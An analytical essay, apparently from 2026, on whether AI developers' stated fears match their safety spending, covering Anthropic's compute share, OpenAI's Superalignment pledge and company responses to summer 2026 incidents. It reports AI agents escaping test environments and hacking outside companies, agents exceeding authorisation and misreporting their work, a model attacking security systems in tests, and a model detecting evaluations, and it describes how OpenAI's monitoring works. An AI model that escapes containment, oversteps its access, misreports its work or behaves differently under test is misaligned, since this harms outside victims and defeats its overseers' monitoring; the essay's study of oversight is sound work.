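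The samples are also small, and the method counts a major research project and a minor update equally. OpenAI's sample is 59 posts, or about six a year, so misclassifying one title could change the raw share for a typical year by 17 percentage points. The regression smooths out some of this, but the companies' margins of error still overlap or nearly do.

The author considers the AI Safety Index a much better comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses it to grade companies' safety practices. A company's practices may not match its spending, since it can adopt a good policy for protecting whistleblowers at little cost, or spend heavily on research that fails. A high grade is therefore better evidence that a company takes precautions than that it gives up much to take them.

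### Do belief and spending line up?

This evidence doesn't establish that more worried companies spend more on safety. Anthropic's leaders appear to be at least as alarmed as their competitors, but we can't tell whether 6% is a high share without comparable figures from those competitors. An OpenAI share of 3% on the same definition would fit the expected pattern, while 9% would contradict it. The publication trends, which are limited evidence, don't support Anthropic's reputation.

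The 6% figure means that a company whose leader wants the industry to slow down used about 94% of its research compute for work other than safety. He could still be sincere, because safety research may need less compute than training a large model, or the company may believe it has to keep up with its rivals to have any influence.

As evidence that Anthropic acts on its beliefs even when doing so is costly, Amodei listed several of its choices in a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. They included delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biological content aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin had listed choices that suggested the opposite, such as deals for $500 billion of compute and heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were costly but thinks other considerations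 forced several of them. Only some of Amodei's examples count as safety investment. Both lists also cover only one company, so they can't show whether a less worried competitor would have made the same choices.

Even if Anthropic turned out to have the highest safety share, its size could be part of the reason. Some safety work, such as designing an evaluation, costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. If two developers each spend $300 million on safety, and their research budgets are $3 billion and $10 billion, their safety shares are 10% and 3%. Google DeepMind's share would also look low because its research includes a lot of science that has little to do with frontier language models.

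Anthropic's customers give it another reason to invest in safety. Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires the same qualities, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut their spending at any time. A company in that position might pay for research into controlling its models even if nobody there feared a catastrophe. Fudan University's analysis similarly describes Anthropic's limits on military use as part of a safety narrative that strengthens the company's market position, and notes that the company won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025.

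A breakdown of the 6% could help separate these motives. Customers benefit directly from research that makes a model follow instructions, but they gain much less from research into whether a future model might deceive its developers. A company that cared only about sales would therefore have little reason to fund the second kind.

Self-selection is harder to separate from belief, because worried people founded Anthropic and worried people apply to work there. Anthropic's planned share structure would give employees special votes, roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so their beliefs may influence more than their own projects. But some of the most worried employees leave. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

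If a company's safety share is high because people who feared AI chose to found or join it, belief still matters. But that wouldn't show how much an established developer, with its staff, customers and investors already in place, would change its budget if its leaders became more afraid.

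## Did earlier safety promises become budgets?

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing the risks of AI, gives the full wording, which compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't commit any of the three executives to spend anything.

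Five months later, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, about as much as on capabilities. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the paper, which the journal Science published in 2024. He and his co-authors argued that without this research, developers would have to either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors willing to take that risk. They based the figure on the size of the stakes, not on an estimate of how much risk the money would remove.

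Anthropic's 6% of research compute in July 2026 is less than a fifth of the one-third share requested. But the request was for a third of a budget that includes salaries and work on ethical use, which is probably easier to reach than a third of research compute.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI had already made a more specific promise. On 5 July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI warned in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that such systems could cause human extinction, might arrive within the decade, and could not yet be controlled. It promised to devote 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Leike wrote at the time that 20% of compute was "not a small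 amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

OpenAI expressed alarm and promised compute in the same document, which was also a job advertisement. The pledge could therefore have helped recruit researchers even if OpenAI never supplied the compute.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other groups. Soon afterwards, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received close to a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 compute. Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources said that it got far less through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between revisions.

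A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) dates the investigation to April 2026. Leike had also complained publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

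OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked him and wrote that safety work had to rise "to match the stakes of each new model". They put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. They may have been as worried as before but less convinced that Superalignment's approach would work. In that case, the low spending would reflect their doubt that more money would help much.

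In July, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would do so over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then posted that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company" (quoted by NDTV).

The original announcement partly supports him. OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment rather than to one team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it also described its work on the safety of current products, such as ChatGPT, as additional to the new effort. If OpenAI later counted that work towards the 20%, it could meet the pledge without doing any more of the research it had announced.

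### How much compute did OpenAI promise?

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute coming in the fourth year.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, and its total doubled each year. These are the shares of each year's compute that the three readings would have given to the work:

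| Year of the pledge | Total compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Second | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Third | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Fourth | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| All four years | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI could keep its promise while safety's share of compute fell to 2.5% in the fourth year. Giving safety a fifth of all compute throughout would have taken 300 units, 15 times what the two less generous readings require. Altman's August 2024 post left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could easily have thought he was promising the 300 units.

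If the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% refers to OpenAI's total compute in the first year, it is about what the last reading of the pledge allows. The reports therefore don't prove that OpenAI broke the literal terms of the pledge, which runs until July 2027.

Saving most of the compute for the end would fit the team's plan, which was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human and then run it on vast amounts of compute. But in Gan's model, it is better to spend on safety early.

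OpenAI could have kept the share from shrinking by promising a fixed percentage of whatever compute it had each year. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by committing to a constant share before it knows how well safety research works, which weakens the objection that nobody knew in 2023 how much compute safety research could use well. The exception is when safety work also speeds up capability research, because the regulator then doesn't know how much it will lose by committing.

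### Between the promise and the budget

The team also needed someone with the authority to release the chips. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team when its requests were refused, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win an argument about compute. He lost that influence in November 2023, after he voted as a board member to fire Altman and the company rehired Altman within days. Five sources said the shortage got worse after that. A sixth said the team had been short of compute from the start, in which case Sutskever's loss of influence can't fully explain the shortage.

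Products compete with safety research for the same chips. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Rosie Campbell, who worked on another OpenAI safety team, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products while she worked there, as Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but the case was about whether the company had abandoned its charitable mission, not the size of its safety budget. None of these accounts shows which projects got the chips that Superalignment had asked for, so competition from products is a plausible but unproven explanation.

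A safety budget can also go unspent because too few people are qualified to use it. When OpenAI announced the team, it urged machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch fields, and a team of 25 might have struggled to make good use of a fifth of the company's compute. The shortage of people can't have been the main obstacle, though, since the team asked for more compute and didn't get it. It could become the main obstacle at a company that promises chips without promising to hire.

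Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it was keeping the pledge. The letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024) asked what OpenAI was doing to provide the 20%, but asked for the actual percentage only if the company did not plan to honour its promise. OpenAI could therefore avoid giving a number by saying that it planned to honour the promise.

OpenAI's own directors may not have been able to check much better. Natasha McCauley, who left the board in November 2023, testified in the same lawsuit that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. More access would have solved only part of the problem. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research. An auditor could have confirmed how many chips Superalignment used and still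 disagreed with OpenAI about which other teams' chips counted toward the promise.

### Safety work that continued

Some safety work has also grown since 2024. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. They include an alignment team, a group that prepares for severe risks, and people who write the rules for how models should behave. Kolter said other teams had taken over some of the research of the groups OpenAI had dissolved.

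Two hundred is eight times the size of the Superalignment team when it closed, but the comparison doesn't measure growth because OpenAI already had other safety staff in 2023. It also doesn't show the safety share.

OpenAI also gave a grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research. The company says its contribution helped make the fund one of the largest of its kind. Unlike an internal promise of compute, a grant has an outside recipient that can tell whether the money arrived.

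After the resignations, OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its main research arm, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. There is a case for this, since researchers who work beside the people building a model have a better chance of changing it before release. But it is harder to tell how much the company spends on safety once these researchers' computing jobs are mixed with everyone else's. Holmes thinks critics have good reason to doubt that the new structure will give safety enough priority.

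### When worried staff resign

Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including John Schulman, another of the company's founders. They may not all have left because they were worried about safety, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very powerful AI responsibly.

These departures spread alarm outside the company. The senators cited news coverage of the resignations in their letter. OpenAI responded by publicly repeating its 20% promise, although by then the team best placed to use the compute no longer existed.

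How much safety work is lost when people resign depends on where they go. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers and ten leave. If six join a competitor's safety team and four become campaigners, the company loses a fifth of its safety staff, but the industry loses only four people. Leike, for example, stayed in the field. Less than two weeks after leaving OpenAI, he announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue the same work with a new team, according to *The Breaking Point* (2025).

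OpenAI points out that some alignment research depends on access to frontier models and large amounts of compute, which independent researchers often can't get. Researchers who leave the industry altogether may therefore be unable to do this work, even if they become campaigners and persuade the public that AI is dangerous.

Resignations can also change how a company makes decisions. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain will probably argue less for safety.

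Sometimes people resign after a cut. Campbell testified that she left OpenAI after learning that it would dissolve her team, because she saw no other job there that would let her do the work she wanted.

When safety staff leave a company quietly, its safety team shrinks without alarming anyone. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it, which gave them a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Altman said the company had never done so, and Kwon promised in the letter to the senators that it would not enforce the ban on criticism unless the ban applied to both sides.

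### How long attention to safety lasts

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team about ten months after announcing it. Research on other industries suggests that attention to safety often fades, even after people have been hurt. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied this in the drug industry in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. According to UT Austin (2016), they found that organisations go through cycles of learning from their mistakes and forgetting what they learned.

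The study covered 146 drug companies, a third of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. In Avnet's *Never Again…*, Polidoro explains that after an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents and did more drug testing. So they put more effort into safety and less into new products.

When a company raises safety spending and cuts other research, safety's share of the research budget rises faster than safety spending does. Suppose a company spends $10 million on safety and $90 million on other research. If it raises safety spending by 20% and cuts other research by 10%, safety's share rises by 29%, from 10% to 12.9%.

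The extra attention to safety didn't last. Polidoro explains in *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the press and the public move on, while a period without accidents makes managers feel safer than they are. New products and cost cuts then seem more urgent. *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* (Safety+Health) also lists staff turnover, reorganisations and new leaders as causes. OpenAI went through turnover, a reorganisation and a board upheaval within a year of its pledge.

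The speed of the first response may matter too. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, which builds on this research, finds that responding late to one serious error affects how well an organisation learns in later cycles.

Regulators and lawsuits could also explain the drug companies' extra testing, so it doesn't show how long a change in belief lasts on its own. If attention fades partly because outside pressure fades, some of the original response was probably a reaction to that pressure.

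The comparison with AI is also imperfect because OpenAI made its 2023 pledge in response to a forecast, not an accident. Nobody had been harmed by a superintelligent system, so there were no victims to sue and no investigation to keep the subject in the news. Attention might therefore fade faster than it did in the drug industry. But a year without a catastrophe doesn't make a forecast of extinction less worrying to someone who believes it.

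## What did AI companies change after the incidents of summer 2026?

In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company. Over the next five months, OpenAI stopped training runs and paid for more monitoring, while Anthropic moved staff to safety work and postponed its next model. Leaders of both companies said the danger had become more urgent. But the companies also had faults to repair, politicians to satisfy and plans to sell shares, any of which could have led to some of the same changes.

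### The incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of them escaped their closed test environment and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and hacked OpenAI's own systems. According to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), the attack was larger and more severe than OpenAI first reported. Independent researchers later found other incidents, which they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet.

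Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Joshua Saxe, until recently Meta's technical lead for AI security, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that Meta, a testing company called Irregular and the British government's AI safety institute each had a similar incident within about a year. He says the industry knew this could happen but did not take basic precautions.

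In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also exceeded their instructions by visiting US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. According to CBS News, the information they read there was public, so they probably did much less harm than the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### What changed, and when

The OpenAI entries below come mainly from its posts *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) covers the September decisions, and Mathur and Ortutay report Anthropic's changes. In every case, the company is the original source.

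| Date in 2026 | Company | Change | Form of safety investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Delay |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Extended monitoring to every use of its unreleased model Astra with tools | Running cost |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | Delay |
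| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Introduced monitoring that costs about 20% of the compute it monitors | Running cost |
| 28 August | OpenAI | Restarted the largest run but held back some small experimental ones | End of most of the delay |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most advanced models | Delay |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Delay |
| By 18 November | OpenAI | Required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage | Staff time, delay |
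| Before 30 November | Anthropic | Moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security | Staff |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Began moving more than 100 others | Staff |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Postponed its next model's training from November to January | Delay |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a trial 14-day wait before new models assist capability research | Delay |

OpenAI also made less specific commitments. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety. In September, Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* described a pledge to invest more in safeguards and alignment, which the company could keep with an increase of any size.

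### How much time did OpenAI give up?

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped the research runs that seemed most likely to cause another one. It soon let models run code again in a limited way, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

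These dates give only a rough idea of how much OpenAI lost. The largest run restarted less than two months after the break-in, and the delay was shorter still if OpenAI wouldn't have been ready to start the run in July anyway. Chips reserved for a paused run can do other work, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests. But engineers who could have been improving models had to rebuild research systems instead. OpenAI says this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either.

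OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first. Much of its other research was still paused at the time, so safety's share of the compute in use could have risen even if OpenAI was doing no more safety research than before.

OpenAI set no fixed length for its September pause. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, NPR reported. A harder problem should therefore mean a longer pause, but OpenAI decides for itself when it is confident enough.

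A few days later, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or dropped it. In November, OpenAI cited the decision as an example of holding a model back to allow more time, which suggests a delay.

Withholding this model is weaker evidence of alarm than it might seem. A company with no fear of catastrophe might also have withheld it, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work. Jain described a trade-off between keeping agents within their instructions and stopping them from giving up too easily, which anyone selling AI agents has to balance. OpenAI also had other models to sell. It had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a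 spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News.

### What does the 20% measure?

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring costs 20% as much as the compute used to run the models it monitors. Software checks a model's internal activity each time the model produces a token, a small unit of text. The software passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model has done and any available reasoning.

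If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system therefore takes staff time and causes some delay, as well as using compute.

The 20% is the extra compute that monitoring uses, relative to the compute being monitored. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that it is not a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. If a developer has 100 units of compute and monitors 25 of them, monitoring takes another 5 units, or 5% of the original total. Even this would overstate the increase since July, because OpenAI already monitored the work it considered riskiest. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

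OpenAI's spending on monitoring probably rose during the autumn. In August, the company required its new monitoring system for all uses of Astra with tools, and for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. By November, it was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings. According to Constantin, OpenAI has said that it won't bill customers for the August system, so it has to cover the cost itself.

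### Anthropic's staff and schedule

Anthropic reacted differently at first. In mid-August, weeks after disclosing its own break-ins, it said it did not need to slow down, Constantin reported. By 12 September, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, and on 30 November he postponed Anthropic's next model.

The dozens of employees who moved first came mainly from the teams that train and run models. Transfers like these reduce capability research as well as adding to safety work. Suppose a developer has 1,000 capability researchers and 200 safety researchers. If it moves 100 people from capability to safety, safety's share rises from 17% to 25%. If it hires 100 new safety researchers instead, the share rises to 23%, and capability research keeps all 1,000 of its researchers.

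The second group of more than 100 people is about 2% of Anthropic's workforce and a larger share of its technical staff. It includes some senior technical leaders, whose departure could slow capability research disproportionately.

Some of these people will work on security rather than alignment. According to Mathur, Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. This work also protects trade secrets, so a company with valuable secrets would pay for much of it anyway.

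Safety accounted for 6% of Anthropic's research compute in July. A later figure would show whether the new safety staff also received compute. If they didn't, they could end up short of chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

The training delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January. A few weeks before the announcement, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would produce as much progress as about 92 weeks did before.

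The delay applies only to the initial training of one model. Anthropic released another model, Claude Fable 5.2, that same November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #194*. A delay at the start of training may not affect customers until the next model would have been ready.

Anthropic is making a smaller sacrifice with its trial 14-day wait, which starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company won't use the model for research that would make later models more capable. Safety researchers get a head start because they may use it as soon as Anthropic clears it for internal use. Capability researchers can presumably keep using the previous model, so they lose only the advantage of the newer one. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days for the most significant advances, which is more than four times as long.

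The company has also let in outside evaluators, as Amodei promised in September. But Mowshowitz writes that AI companies have not given such evaluators the full, employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

### Repairs and existing rules

OpenAI would have had to make many of its changes even if nobody there feared a catastrophe, because its agents had broken into another company and could have done so again if it had left its systems unchanged. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, argues that the company deals with problems only when they emerge. He contrasts this with aviation and nuclear engineering, where experts build in redundancy so that a single failure doesn't cause a disaster (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). If he is right,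 OpenAI's safety spending depends more on damage already done than on estimated risk, and spending this way would do little to protect against a danger whose first failure is irreversible.

Saxe's account of the break-in supports this. He says OpenAI's models had already escaped their environment twice, but had stayed within the company's own systems, and that OpenAI wrongly thought it had fixed the problem. Saxe worked at Meta, so he is describing these events as an outsider. But if he is right, OpenAI had strong evidence of the danger before the attack on Hugging Face, and its long pauses came only afterwards.

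The third escape showed that the earlier repair had failed, which was new information. It also had a victim outside OpenAI and brought the company a lot of bad publicity. The much stronger response is easier to explain if the victim and the publicity mattered too.

Astra had no part in the break-in, so repairs can't explain the restrictions on it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's preparedness framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

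A rule like this can lead a company to spend more on an old worry, even if the managers who apply it are not especially worried. It is also less vague than OpenAI's 20% pledge, because it ties the company's duties to test results.

But OpenAI also judges whether its safeguards are good enough. In a post on 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Its evidence included a simulated test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a difficult task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

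That result is less reassuring if Astra could detect that it was being tested. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that it could do so about half the time during safety testing. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Rodriguez nevertheless calls the earlier training pause expensive and admirable. OpenAI was apparently willing to lose several weeks to the pause, but not to delay the release until the testers were sure.

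### Pressure from outside

Some of the pressure on AI companies came too late to explain their first changes. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September prompted responses from lawmakers in both parties, but OpenAI had announced its first training pause three weeks earlier. The resignation could have influenced Amodei and Altman, who both called for a slowdown on 12 September. OpenAI had also faced closer scrutiny since July, so it made its August decisions under some pressure too.

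Politicians disagreed about whether AI companies should be more careful. CBS News reported that President Trump called the idea that AI might endanger humanity a "hoax" and dismissed calls for stronger guardrails. Political figures from both parties supported limits on AI. The day before AI executives met Trump, OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which could look like an attempt to appear responsible. A company that wanted only to please Trump had little reason to announce that its model was not safe enough, but it had more reason to do so if it was worried about Congress.

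Share sales could also have affected both companies. In September, Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until 2027, and cited safety. A private company may find it easier to take costly precautions because it answers to fewer investors. It may also have been a bad time to sell shares, because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into someone else's systems. Postponing the listing doesn't make AI safer unless OpenAI uses the extra freedom to do more safety work.

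Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November and announced its training delay 11 days later. If it had wanted the delay to increase the proceeds, it would have done better to announce it before the sale. However, its long campaign for AI safety preceded the listing and could have increased the amount raised.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay. Other news may have caused the rise, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss. The decision is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic would slow down if its shareholders lost money as a result.

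The delay also had a political purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as showing that the company believes in the laws he proposes. Those laws would require risk assessments and independent testing, and would limit how fast the frontier advances. A critic could reply that Anthropic's money lets it meet such requirements more easily than a small competitor could, and that a law would make its rivals accept the delay too.

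Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also proposes things that a company seeking protection would probably leave out. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees with him on both points. Self-interest could still explain part of the campaign, but not Anthropic's request to remain exposed to lawsuits.

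### Evidence that beliefs changed

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that internal results had led him to expect progress to continue at its current speed until AI systems increasingly drove their own development. He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

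The essay came before OpenAI's September pause and the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, so the beliefs in it could have contributed to both. It came too late to be a record of what he believed before the July and August measures. Some of his worry was much older. He describes a night in 2023 when he and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than people in their lifetimes. This suggests that by 2026 he thought the danger was closer, rather than that he had only just discovered it.

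Pachocki also reported that one of OpenAI's main safety tools was becoming less reliable. The company monitors models partly by reading the reasoning they write down before answering, and newer models can do more without writing it down. In the model of a single decision-maker, a moderate fall in the effectiveness of safety work is a reason to spend more on it. OpenAI's wider monitoring and its research into other ways of detecting misbehaviour fit that prediction.

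The best evidence from Anthropic is the change in its position between August and November. In his November essay, Amodei explains the change by saying that everything is now happening faster, which makes the trade-offs more acute. METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's research also alarmed many people outside the company. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Paul Christiano responded that there was a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months".

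Amodei called for a slowdown in September, about two months before METR's report, so the report can't have caused his call. It could have contributed to the November delay. But METR worked from Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, so the company's leaders may have known about the acceleration before anyone else. The report's date is therefore not a reliable guide to when their beliefs changed.

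Amodei said that the delay was not a response to a safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. If so, the delay was not a repair, unlike OpenAI's July shutdown. The summer's incidents could still have had a slower effect by persuading him that the company's old safety standard was too low. But they can't have been enough on their own, since Anthropic still saw no need to slow down soon after it disclosed them.

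Meta would be a useful comparison, because Saxe says it also had an incident, and Zuckerberg sounded less alarmed than Amodei in September. If Meta's safety share rose by as much as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, pressure on the whole industry would be the more likely cause. A much smaller rise would suggest that the leaders' beliefs mattered, provided that Meta's incident was about as serious. Formal promises don't help to distinguish these explanations, because Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceXAI all signed the same White House document in September and promised to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware.

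Meta or Google could also copy Anthropic's precautions without becoming more worried. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Those companies then usually take more interest in those practices, because they want to hire the same people. Mowshowitz likes this but warns that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want Anthropic to hire them. A competitor could then spend money on a precaution that matters less to recruits than the competitor believes.

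## Has fear of rivals held back safety spending in practice?

Companies don't report how much more safety work they would have done without competitors. The best evidence comes from cases where a company was openly worried about both AI's risks and a rival, and had to choose which worry to act on. Most of these cases involve Anthropic, because Amodei has written and spoken about both worries at length.

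A company may fear that a rival will build something dangerous or use a powerful system to dominate everyone else. It may also just fear losing customers. Both fears give it a reason to hurry, but losing customers wouldn't worry someone who cared only about preventing a catastrophe.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In the earliest case, fear of a race made a company more cautious. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it was afraid of starting a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on sale, and Anthropic no longer had this reason to wait.

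Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. This gave Anthropic a commercial reason to pay for safeguards early, since it would have had to pause training if they were late.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

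The same reasoning kept a company racing in the two-company game when its own caution did not reduce the danger. It fails if everyone adopts it. Suppose three developers are within two months of each other, and each will pause only if it is six months ahead. None of them will pause, even if all three think the danger is severe and would gladly stop together.

It is also hard to know who is ahead. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, no paid product from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long.

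Anthropic held its model Mythos back from February to June 2026, starting in the same month that it stopped promising to pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's later estimate that the delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The weaker policy therefore didn't stop Anthropic from choosing to give up some of its lead, though it did make the next such choice easier to avoid.

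### OpenAI's rival clause

The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework announced in April 2025 also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and said the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

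When OpenAI classified Astra as critical on 1 September 2026, it still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* had reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the wording on rivals may change. The other changes OpenAI announced at the time made its safeguards stricter.

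Anthropic's condition depends on how far ahead it is, so a close competitor can free it from having to pause without doing anything reckless. OpenAI's condition requires a competitor to release a dangerous system first.

OpenAI's condition makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already use a competitor's unguarded model to plan an attack, guarding a second model prevents less harm than guarding the first would have. But a competitor's uncontrollable model doesn't make OpenAI's own safer. If each of two models has an independent 10% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe, releasing the second raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, which is almost as large an increase as the first release caused.

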